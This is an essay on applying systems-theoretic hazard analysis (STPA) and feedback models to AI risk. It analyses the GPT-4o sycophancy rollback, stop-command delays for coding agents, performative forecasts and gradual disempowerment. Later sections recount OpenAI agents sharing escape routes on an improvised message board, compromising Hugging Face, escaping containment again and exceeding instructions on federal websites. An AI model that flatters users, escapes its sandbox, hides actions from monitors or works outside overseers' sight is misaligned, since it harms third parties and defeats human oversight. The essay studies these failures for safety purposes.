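The AI system and the regional grid form what engineers call a control loop. The system is the controller, and the grid is the controlled process. The system's control actions are opening and closing circuit breakers, and its feedback is the readings it gets from sensors on the lines. It uses the readings to update its process model, the stored values that represent the state of the grid. If the process model shows a line as overloaded, the system disconnects the line, receives new readings, and updates the model again. A human controller's process model is their beliefs about the grid.

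In the six-step blackout, an update changed how the AI system read a sensor, and the system then disconnected lines that it should have left alone. The fault was in the system's process model. Disconnecting the lines would have been right if they had been overloaded. The sensor was accurate and the breakers opened on command, so testing them afterwards would have revealed nothing to repair. The two people on duty were also controllers, with the AI system as their controlled process, and they wrongly believed that it was running normally.

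### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and are based on the assumption that accidents start with a failed part or human error. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), argues that more and more accidents happen while every part is working as intended. Her theory of accidents, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), treats safety as a control problem. Every system has safety constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor, and losses occur when the controls fail to enforce them. STPA applies this theory to a system before anything has gone wrong.

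John Thomas, in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2024), illustrates the theory with the Mars Polar Lander. As the lander came down, its legs unfolded on schedule. Sensors in the footpads picked up the vibration, as they should have, and sent a brief signal to the computer. The computer registered a touchdown and shut off the engines, as its specification required, and the lander hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour. Nobody had written a requirement that the software keep the engines running until there was an active sign of landing. The safety assessment, which looked for failures of parts, missed the gap. Showing that the touchdown sensors had a one-in-a-billion chance of all failing together would have been irrelevant, because none of them failed.

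People can share a wrong process model for years. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, while operators were restarting it after maintenance. They were warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone, including the designers, believed could not react with the catalyst. Scientists had shown this for the original catalyst, but its composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. The two reacted and gave off gas. An automatic system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which trapped the gas. Leveson points out that no physical control failed until the reactor burst. Shell already had evidence against the belief from similar incidents at other sites, but it had not changed how people at Moerdijk ran the plant.

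Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, whereas engineers normally combine the probability of a failure with its severity. By her definition, the risk at Moerdijk rose when the catalyst changed and nobody retested it, even though no valve or sensor had become less reliable.

A manager can inspect controls today, without waiting for enough accidents to estimate a rate. But inspection does not give him a number to weigh against the cost of improving them. The director of the grid company could use Leveson's definition to find out which faults a small night shift would miss, but not to decide whether catching them is worth £100 million. Whether an analysis can do without likelihoods is disputed.

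### The four steps

An analyst carries out STPA as follows:

1. Name the losses and the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Turning a hazard round gives a safety constraint. If the hazard is that a lander's engines stop in mid-air, the constraint is that they must run until it lands.
2. Draw the control structure. The drawing shows every controller and what it controls, with control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up. A controller often has another controller above it, as an operator has a manager.
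3. Find the unsafe control actions, by asking of each control action when it would lead to one of the hazards.
4. Explain how each unsafe control action, or the hazard itself, could occur. Each explanation is a loss scenario.

Loss scenarios in this sense are much narrower than the scenarios that the Centre for Future Generations or the British government wrote. Each covers one action and its causes, and can leave out who leads AI development and how fast it is moving. Like the broader scenarios, a loss scenario describes what could happen.

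A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller does not take it when the situation requires it.
- The controller takes it when it leads to a hazard.
- The controller takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

Whether an action is unsafe almost always depends on the situation, so the analyst records the situation along with every action. For example, shutting off a lander's engines is correct once it has landed but disastrous while it is still in the air.

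For the fourth step, Thomas sorts loss scenarios into four classes according to where in the loop things go wrong. Applied to a lander whose engines stop in mid-air, they are:

- **Controller behaviour.** The feedback correctly shows that the lander is in the air, and the computer shuts off the engines anyway, perhaps because its designers told it to ignore the touchdown sensors after any fault.
- **Feedback path.** The lander is in the air, but the feedback does not show it. This is what happened on Mars.
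- **Control path.** The computer sends no shut-off command, but the engines receive one, for example from another controller.
- **Controlled process.** The engines receive no command and stop anyway, for example because they have run out of fuel.

Combining the four classes with the four ways a control action can be unsafe gives 16 standard scenarios for each action. The analyst asks people who know the system what could cause each scenario, both with and without a broken part. Thomas reports that in every project so far, his procedure has uncovered critical causes that people had overlooked, though it has more rules and takes longer to teach. He invented the procedure and made this count himself, and a second look by almost any method might have found something people had missed.

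### Withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company watched early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

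OpenAI did not describe these events in STPA's terms, but its accounts contain enough detail for an analyst to do so.

**Losses and hazards.** The main loss would be harm to a user, such as someone who acts on a dangerous impulse because the model encouraged it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first, shorter account, OpenAI acknowledges that flattering conversations can cause distress. Neither account reports an injury to a particular person. The hazard is that ChatGPT flatters and validates people who rely on it for personal advice. Most of them come to little harm, but the hazard can lead to a loss when outside conditions are bad enough, as when the user is in a crisis. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in 100,000 of them was in such a crisis (an invented figure), that would be 5,000 people.

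In this control structure, the controller is the group of people at OpenAI who decide on releases, and the controlled process is the model as people use it in ChatGPT. The group can release an update, change the system prompt or withdraw the update. Before a release, it gets feedback from automated tests, from staff who try the model by hand and from A/B tests, in which a small number of users receive the new version. After the release, it also gets usage data and comments from everyone else.

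The feedback before the release supported the belief that the update was a modest improvement that people liked. OpenAI says its automated tests generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. It expected so little change that it did not announce the update in advance. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy.

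The feedback probably had a deeper problem. OpenAI had added a reward to this update's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Its A/B tests also use these ratings, along with users' preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI was therefore testing the model partly on the same kind of approval it had trained the model to win, so a sycophantic model would be expected to do well.

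**Unsafe control actions.** "Withdraw the update" can be unsafe in all four ways:

| How it is unsafe | What OpenAI does |
|---|---|
| Not taken | Leaves the update in place while it is encouraging people to harm themselves or others |
| Taken | Withdraws a harmless update and brings back an older version with a worse fault |
| Wrong time | Withdraws the update after people have come to harm, or before its servers can run the older version reliably |
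| Wrong duration | Stops the withdrawal partway, so that some people keep the flattering version |

Some people had the update for up to five days, though they had the new system prompt for the last day or two. The withdrawal came too late if anyone had already been harmed.

OpenAI's accounts contain no case of it withdrawing a harmless update, so this example is invented. Suppose an older model sometimes gives wrong doses for common medicines, and an update corrects this but also makes the model blunter. Thousands of people complain about its tone. The company, remembering April 2025, withdraws the update within hours, and the wrong doses come back. An analyst who sees withdrawal as the cautious choice, as people tend to, may never examine it. If the older model had no such fault and the company lost only some revenue, the withdrawal would count as unsafe only if the analyst had listed lost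 revenue among the losses.

**Loss scenarios.** For the case in which OpenAI leaves a harmful update in place, the four classes give four different explanations:

- **Controller behaviour.** The feedback shows the harm, and the company keeps the update anyway. It made a similar mistake before the release, when it knew of the testers' doubts and launched because the users in the A/B test had responded well. OpenAI now describes this as the wrong call.
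- **Feedback path.** The update is doing harm, but the feedback does not show it, because no test measures sycophancy and people who enjoy flattery give it good ratings.
- **Control path.** The company orders the withdrawal, but the older version does not reach everyone in time. The real withdrawal took about a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.
- **Controlled process.** The older version reaches everyone, and the harm continues because that version flatters people too. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, so this would have been worth checking.

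The case of the harmless update needs separate explanations. A small group of users may complain so loudly that the feedback misrepresents everyone else's experience, or the company may overreact to accurate feedback because of its last mistake.

Sorting the explanations this way is useful because each class needs a different remedy. OpenAI announced six changes to its process. Several improve the feedback, including better tests and an optional trial for users who want to comment before a launch. Another changes how the company decides, by letting doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B test looks good. None would make a withdrawal faster. That may be reasonable, since in April the company took longer to discover the problem than to restore the old version. An analyst examining the control path would still ask whether a day is fast enough to withdraw a worse update.

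Fitting events to the four steps is easy in hindsight and does not show that an analyst would have thought of flattery beforehand. In this case she would at least have had a good chance, because people at OpenAI were already talking about it.

### A stop command that comes too late

The largest recent application to AI concerns a coding agent working inside the company that developed it. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, modelled a generic AI developer from public documents, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI. They assumed that the company already monitors its agents, restricts what they can do and has people review their code. They then asked how it could still lose the ability to check, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

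The analysis lists six losses and eight hazards. Its control structure has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the AI agent, which controls the company's code. Together, they have seven control actions, and the analysis lists 22 unsafe versions of those actions.

The team then used a language model to help generate about 250 loss scenarios, or roughly 11 for each unsafe action. These were too specific to be very useful, so the team had another instance of the model group them into general types. The team reports approximately 30 types, although its table has 35. Ten concern the controller's behaviour, nine the feedback path, seven the control path and nine the controlled process.

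In one of the 22, the safety team sends a valid command to stop the agent, and the agent stops, but it has already produced something harmful. Carlucci and colleagues give several explanations. The safety team may see the problem at once and then wait for the organisation to approve the command. A warning may sit in a queue. Or automated systems may already have picked up the agent's output, in which case stopping the agent does not stop the harm. The public documents suggest a delay of about 30 minutes between the end of an agent's session and a human review, where they specify one at all. A test of the stop command alone would show that it works, and would miss the problem completely. (Delays can also compound over time, which a list of single actions does not capture.)

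The table also contains a case similar to that of the harmless update, in which someone stops a model that is operating normally. One explanation is that an earlier safety failure has made the controller too quick to intervene. One consequence is that people lose trust in whoever gave the order and are less likely to comply with the next one, which may be justified. A company that withdrew harmless updates could face the same consequence.

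One column of the table is empty because the analysts recorded no case in which a controller stops an action too soon or continues it for too long. Yet one of the seven actions is to replace a model's harmful output with a response from a more trusted model, and the safety team could surely stop doing that while the harmful output continued. Analysts can use the four ways an action can be unsafe as a reminder of where to look, but they can still miss cases.

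Carlucci and colleagues used two other methods alongside STPA, and with each they found problems that STPA had not revealed. One method was to check whether developers' published safety frameworks describe complete control loops. In the published record, they found someone who can authorise temporary use of a model inside the company before a full audit, but nobody who can pause or restrict its use. They note that such a person may exist without the company having disclosed it. The finding is useful because outsiders can ask a developer to name the person with the authority to withdraw a model.

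With the other method, analysts look for trouble in ordinary work. Over several months, staff may grant an agent more and more exceptions to its permissions and remove monitoring rules that never seem to catch anything, while the amount of code people must review keeps growing. Each change is reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards. STPA relies on a diagram of the control structure, so an analyst can miss this kind of gradual change unless she redraws the diagram.

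### What is different about AI

An analyst who is new to AI may not know which causes to look for. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, offer her a table of prompts that links each cause of lost control to features of AI. For example, a human controller's rules for deciding what to do may be inadequate because:

- the AI system processes information much faster than she does
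- it knows more than she does and reasons better
- it has become so valuable that people depend on it
- AI is developing faster than the regulations that should tell her what limits to enforce.

They expect actions at the wrong time or of the wrong duration to be especially hard to prevent when the AI system is much faster than the person in charge of it.

Engineers analysing a particular system can read the table from effects to causes, while regulators can read it from causes to effects to see how much harm they might prevent by dealing with one feature of AI. Barrett and colleagues apply the table to an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages.

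The table covers only one simple control structure, where people control a process that contains an AI system. It leaves out groups of interacting AI agents, AI systems that modify their own training, AI systems that act as controllers, and situations where nobody is in charge. Many of the scenarios that worry people most involve one of these, including the gradual handover of decisions that Bales describes.

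Barrett and colleagues also consider whether STPA makes sense for an AI system so capable that nobody could control it. They say it could still help designers recognise that the system is uncontrollable and that they should not build it. That would be valuable, but it depends on the designers noticing the problem, because they can draw an arrow labelled "shut down" from a person to a superintelligence whether or not the command would work.

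*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three existing kinds of AI system, with three control diagrams for each. One system warns doctors in the Netherlands that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, another adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes in Canada, and the third generates images that artists use for storyboards. The losses considered for the image generator include reduced creativity and diversity, which traditional safety engineers would be unlikely to list.

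An AI system's place in the control structure can change even if its software doesn't. A sepsis warning system is a tool that doctors use, but if a hospital requires them to act on its warnings, it becomes a controller and the doctors' decisions become part of what it controls.

Rismani and colleagues add a class of loss scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the safeguards. The GPT-4o update fits this description well. They describe these scenarios as unique to AI, but a similar problem occurred at Moerdijk, where the catalyst changed while the safety measures were still based on the old one. The problem may occur more often with AI, since OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

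### How well it works

The process industry has relied for about 60 years on an older method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team goes through a plant's design and asks what would happen if conditions departed from what the designers intended, for example if a pipe had no flow. Leveson considers HAZOP very powerful and reports a 2022 comparison between it and STPA at a fertiliser plant.

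Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team analysed its system for removing carbon dioxide and recommended 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because nothing required the seal gas supply to shut off when the methanator tripped. None of the 436 actions dealt with this missing requirement. An STPA team then analysed the same system, using only information from before the plant opened and knowing nothing about the fire. It identified the causes and corrective actions that the plant had discovered after the fire. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, took less than half the time and knew the plant less well, although it could ask specific questions about the design.

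This is a good result for STPA, but it comes from one plant, where HAZOP had already missed the cause of the fire, so the comparison could not have favored HAZOP on finding that cause. A fairer test would include accidents that STPA teams had failed to anticipate. Thomas also appears to have co-written the comparison, though the reference is too garbled to be certain. Leveson herself says that there have been very few scientific comparisons, that the published ones have methodological weaknesses, and that more are needed.

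There is even less evidence on how STPA compares with other methods for AI. Carlucci and colleagues ruled out HAZOP and several methods based on component failures by argument, without trying them on their coding agent. One strong reason they give is that fault trees and similar methods assume an identifiable event that sets off the accident, and there may be no such event when people lose control gradually. Barrett and colleagues did not compare STPA with other methods either, and they do not claim that their framework is the best available. Sean Fillingham worked on both papers, so their shared preference for STPA is not fully independent.

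STPA also depends heavily on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other people working from the same documents would draw a different control structure and find different hazards. In the GPT-4o analysis above, users are part of the controlled process. Another analyst could treat them as controllers, because they decide whether to follow the model's advice. That analyst would then find that a user can act unsafely by continuing to follow advice that has begun to harm her, which the first analysis leaves out. This leads to different remedies, such as warning people directly. Neither control structure is wrong, and the main defence of STPA against this subjectivity is that readers can see the structure and object to it.

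The number of loss scenarios an analysis finds can also depend on how much information the analysts have. For the sepsis warning, Rismani and colleagues relied mainly on one meeting with the developers and a published paper. For the image generator, they held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. If they found more ways for the image generator to cause a loss, the extra research could be the reason, rather than a difference between the systems.

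Drawing the structure gets harder as the system gets larger. Inside a company, an analyst can usually find out who can stop a release. In an economy, many governments, firms and customers each have a little control, and some arrows in the drawing will represent powers that nobody has ever used.

No version of the method guarantees that the list is complete, and Barrett and colleagues know of no hazard analysis technique that could. Thomas's 16 standard scenarios ensure that the analyst considers every part of the loop for each action she has listed, but they don't cover an action or controller she left out of the diagram. Carlucci and colleagues warn that using a language model to fill in the details can also skew which scenarios people consider, and they ask readers to treat their results as candidates.

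Carlucci and colleagues also leave the results unranked. Estimating severity and likelihood would require records of past incidents and of how well the monitoring performs, which developers do not publish, and the team thinks that numbers produced without those records would give a false impression of precision. That is honest, but it gives a developer that can fix only three of the 35 types no advice on which to choose. The team leaves that decision to analysts inside the company, who can see the records, while outsiders, including most regulators, have only the list.

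## How responses and delays change the path

In the analysis of the coding agent, the safety team could send a valid stop command too late. An analyst can record that case with STPA, but she can't tell from her list how much delay is too much. To work that out, she needs a model in which the danger keeps growing while people respond to it.

### Loops and delay

A feedback loop is a chain of causes that leads back to where it started. In a reinforcing loop, a change leads to more change in the same direction. For example, if the grid company gives its AI system more of the work, the staff get less practice and become worse at running the grid by hand, which gives the company more reason to hand over the rest. In a balancing loop, such as a working control loop, a change leads to pressure in the opposite direction. Delay is the time between a change and the response to it. If the delay is long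 enough, people respond to a situation that no longer exists.

Take an invented company whose AI agents write code and send payments, while people review the agents' actions afterwards. The backlog of unreviewed actions stands at 100 (thousand, say). It has been growing 20% a month, because agents build on one another's unreviewed work and so produce more of it. Above 130, reviewers find serious mistakes too late to reverse them, and a loss follows. The company now brings in extra reviewers, enough each month to clear 30% of the backlog shown in the latest report. If that report is d months old, then

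next month = 1.2 × this month − 0.3 × the reading from d months ago

The first term is the reinforcing loop and the second is the balancing loop. If the report is up to date, the company sees a backlog of 100 and clears 30, which leaves 120 − 30 = 90. If the report is six months old, the company sees a backlog of 33 and clears only 10, which leaves 120 − 10 = 110.

| Month | No extra review | d = 0 | d = 3 | d = 6 |
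|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 90 | 103 | 110 |
| 2 | 144 | 81 | 102 | 120 |
| 3 | 173 | 73 | 98 | 129 |
| 4 | 207 | 66 | 87 | 138 |
| 5 | 249 | 59 | 74 | 145 |
| 6 | 299 | 53 | 58 | 149 |

With no delay, the backlog falls at once. With a three-month delay, it peaks near 103 and then falls. With a six-month delay, it passes 130 in month 4 and peaks near 149. Adding reviewers prevents the loss in the first two cases but not in the third. The backlog eventually comes down there too, so a manager who looked only at the trend after month 6 would think the extra reviewers had worked.

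With a delay of five months instead of six, the backlog peaks at 124 and the company narrowly escapes the loss. A stronger response can also make up for a slow one. If the company cleared 40% of the six-month-old figure instead of 30%, the backlog would peak at about 115. But a delayed response also stops late. In the three-month case, the company would by month 10 be paying reviewers to clear more actions than exist. That is harmless here, but keeping an emergency restriction in place for months after the emergency had ended could do real damage.

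### The forecast inside a forecast

Nobody can give the probability of a loss at this company without also guessing what its managers will do. Suppose a forecaster thinks that delays of zero, three and six months are equally likely. If the company brings in the extra reviewers, the probability of a loss is one in three. If it doesn't, the loss is certain, since the backlog passes 130 in month 2. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the company will act, so

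P(loss) = 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.47

Her colleague agrees with her about every detail of the backlog but puts the chance of action at 40%, so he gets 0.73. They may appear to disagree about how dangerous AI agents are, but they disagree only about how likely managers are to act. Any unconditional forecast of a loss that people could prevent includes an unstated forecast of how likely they are to act.

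A manager deciding whether to hire reviewers needs to know P(loss if action A is taken), which is one in three here, and P(loss if A is not taken), which is one. Neither number depends on how likely the managers are to take A. The 47% is of little use to him because it includes someone else's guess about his own decision.

The word "if" has to mean "if somebody were to take the action", and past records may not show what would happen in that case. Companies tend to pause AI training after something has gone wrong, so incidents could be more common at companies that have paused than at those that haven't, even if every pause helped.

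### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Some forecasts include a guess about how people will respond, and also influence that response. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures. The disease then spreads less than predicted, so the forecast looks wrong in hindsight, largely because people acted on it. If a forecaster gave a 90% probability to a loss that her warning then helped to prevent, her squared error would be 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1.

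Other forecasts help bring about what they describe. If a government reads that a rival will certainly race to build AI weapons, it has a reason to start first, and investors who sell after reading a bleak scenario can push prices towards it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys research on both self-fulfilling prophecies and predictions that make themselves inaccurate.

The survey's subject takes its name from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, who gave it a mathematical form. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In ordinary machine learning, a model learns from data that stay the same whatever it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. Write θ for the model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises once people act on its predictions, and ℓ for its error on a case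 z. Its average error, called the performative risk, is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Changing a model's parameters, θ, changes both its predictions and the cases that arise. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the cases the first model brings about. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the cases it would bring about.

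A forecaster who publishes a single probability p can face the same problem. Suppose companies take more care when her forecast is higher, so that the real probability of a loss is 0.9 − 0.8p. She publishes 90%, companies work hard, and the probability falls to 18%. She publishes 18% for the following year, companies relax, and the probability rises to 76%. She publishes 76%, and it falls to 30%. If she keeps correcting herself, her forecasts settle at the stable point of 50%, the one forecast that is still accurate after everyone has acted on it. Her corrections are themselves a balancing loop with a delay of one round. If each extra point in her forecast lowered the real probability by more than one point, the swings would grow instead of shrinking. The main results in Perdomo and colleagues' paper are conditions under which repeated retraining settles down in this way.

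An exaggerated forecast can prevent more losses than an accurate one. With an accurate forecast of 50%, half of the years end in a loss, whereas the forecaster's exaggerated 90% left a probability of only 18%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call the aim of predicting accurately learning and the aim of changing the outcome steering. Doctors have reason to steer, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out, because they predict a disease partly to prevent it. A forecaster can steer by exaggerating only until companies notice that her numbers are too high.

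Accuracy scores can also reward forecasters for making a bad outcome more likely. In one hypothetical case, the probability of an arms race is 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the published forecast, so predicting a race makes it more likely. A forecast of 50% is again stable, with an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster announces that a race is certain, its probability rises to 90% and her expected error drops to 0.1. Announcing that a race is impossible would hold its probability to 10% and give her the same expected error, though everyone else would much prefer that forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that predictions can shape outcomes and still be indistinguishable from the truth by any practical test. A good record therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster foresaw events without influencing them.

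This theory works best where a model makes many predictions and people react to them in a regular way, as with traffic or recommended videos. Reactions to a warning about a rare loss are much less regular. For these warnings, nobody knows the real value corresponding to the invented 0.8, and a government that ignored one warning may overreact to the next.

### When the correction weakens

In the backlog model, the company can always clear 30% of what it sees. But *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a pathway on which people's power to correct the problem shrinks while they are using it. This can happen without any AI system seizing control or a sudden jump in capabilities.

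"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so a system that neglects people too badly fails. The paper notes that labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century and that consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI systems replace human workers in most jobs, both kinds of influence weaken together. Strikers have no leverage over a company that doesn't need them, and people without wages have little to spend.

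Several reinforcing loops then push in the same direction:

- People expect AI to take over a profession, so fewer of them train for it, which leaves employers more dependent on AI.
- Companies grow richer by replacing workers and use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier.
- A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens, who then find it harder to defend their economic position through politics.

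Competition to hand decisions to AI, one of Bales's routes to catastrophe, adds to all of these.

A small change to the backlog model shows why this could be hard to notice. If the company has perfectly current reports but the share it can clear falls by a tenth each month, from 30% to 27% to 24.3% and so on, the backlog drops for four months, to about 79. It then climbs slowly and passes 130 in month 13. For most of the first year, the backlog would be below its starting level and the company would have no obvious reason for alarm. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in the economy. In their milder case, people grow richer in absolute terms while their share of income and decisions shrinks. In the extreme case, people can no longer afford land, energy or food.

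Labour's steady 60% share can also support the opposite view, because it has survived a century of automation. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may compete across nearly all cognitive work. Their case depends heavily on that assumption. It also depends on how fast the loops run, which they do not estimate. If voters became frightened while politicians still needed them, they might get laws passed that protected their influence. Kulveit and colleagues explain how such a correction could fail, and they say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Their argument leaves open whether the correction would come too late.

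### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's later reports describe in unusual detail how feedback arrived and how people responded to it.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in training runs that May. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note on an internal software server asking other agents for it. Other agents found the note and left their own, and the server became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had intended. Agents that found a way onto the internet told the rest how, which gave more agents access and more to share, in a reinforcing loop. OpenAI also found that one training run had rewarded agents for probing the systems around them, which may have made the later behaviour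 more likely.

OpenAI had several chances to notice. The table combines that account with its technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders handling the July response did not grasp that the board existed or why it mattered |
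| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the research network | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The server had crashed, and agents had gained administrator access to it | Staff took it offline, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of the server's credentials | Staff began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

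By 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents were back on the internet and had rebuilt the message board. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, looking for answers to their test. Most already had the right answer but wrongly believed the grader would require more. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data were safe. It told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

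Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting in May and the alert that led to a full response. The agents had finished with Hugging Face six days before that alert. The delay had several causes. In May the feedback path failed, and existing information did not reach the people who needed it. On 27 June the information arrived, but the controllers decided it didn't require a stop. On 5 July they acted promptly but on a mistaken process model. They repaired what they believed was a compromised server, but the larger problem was a group of agents that could compromise it again. OpenAI accepts in the technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

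Stopping the model took time too. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models. They found one more copy running and shut it down on 29 July.

### Pauses, restarts and a second escape

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. The company cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. Reuters asked when the two-week pause had begun, but the company did not reply (*OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*).

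OpenAI also aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a high-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. Such a rule would have changed the default from continuing to pausing on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The company estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

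OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its large run on 28 August. On 20 September a research model in training escaped again. It exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the company's kill switch failed.

OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. News outlets gave different accounts of this second pause. Condon (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. The Hans India, in *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, attributed it to the escape on 20 September. OpenAI told the Associated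 Press that it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

Training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the live internet and practising on stored copies of web pages. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says the company had by then informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

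In November OpenAI described Control Room, a central system for stopping its models. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a model stops within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it, and no model can run if Control Room itself fails. The 35 seconds cover only the time after that decision. In July most of the delay came earlier, in noticing the problem, telling the right people and deciding that it was serious. OpenAI credits an automated monitor with catching the September escape.

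Outsiders have also responded. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over unsafe testing, citing at least 80 incidents. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and argues that every major developer faces such risks. It has also agreed to let four outside groups study its internal models and monitoring, although it can withhold some material. This access could give outsiders their own feedback, which they mostly lacked in July.

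### There is only one OpenAI

The sequence of events can't show whether OpenAI's August pause worked, because there is no comparison case without the pause. The September escape doesn't prove that the pause failed, since agents might otherwise have escaped sooner or done more harm. In September a monitor caught the model and the known damage was much smaller, but that isn't enough to conclude that the response succeeded.

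The company also changed many things at once. Between July and September it isolated its test environments, expanded its monitoring, revised its training and worked with different models. In October it removed internet access. If no further escape occurs, the reason could be any of these changes, or luck. Incident counts are also hard to interpret, because much of the long list of affected organisations comes from a review that OpenAI began after July, and searching harder turns up more incidents.

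OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its public products at the time, which it had switched off for these tests, would have prevented the incident. It ran one of them on records of the agents' behaviour and found that this safeguard would have flagged many dangerous actions. This is decent evidence that the safeguard can recognise such actions, but weaker evidence that the safeguards would have prevented the incident. The agents might have tried something else once blocked, and an alert prevents nothing if people let the work continue, as they did on 27 June.

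OpenAI ran a more informative, controlled comparison. It built simulated tests from the hardest tasks in the original evaluation and checked whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had taken part in the incident, did so in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. The test conditions were the same, but the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which change in training was responsible. OpenAI had another escape, involving a research model, within three weeks of publishing the result.

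### Stories about bad AI as training data

Language models learn from text, and much of the text about AI describes it lying, seizing power or resisting shutdown. Some researchers worry that models pick up this behaviour from it, a problem they call self-fulfilling misalignment. If they are right, writing about AI losses could make those losses more likely.

Unlike the effects of OpenAI's pauses, this can be tested by training the same model several times with one thing changed. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as the first controlled study of the question. The team trained four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two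 were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

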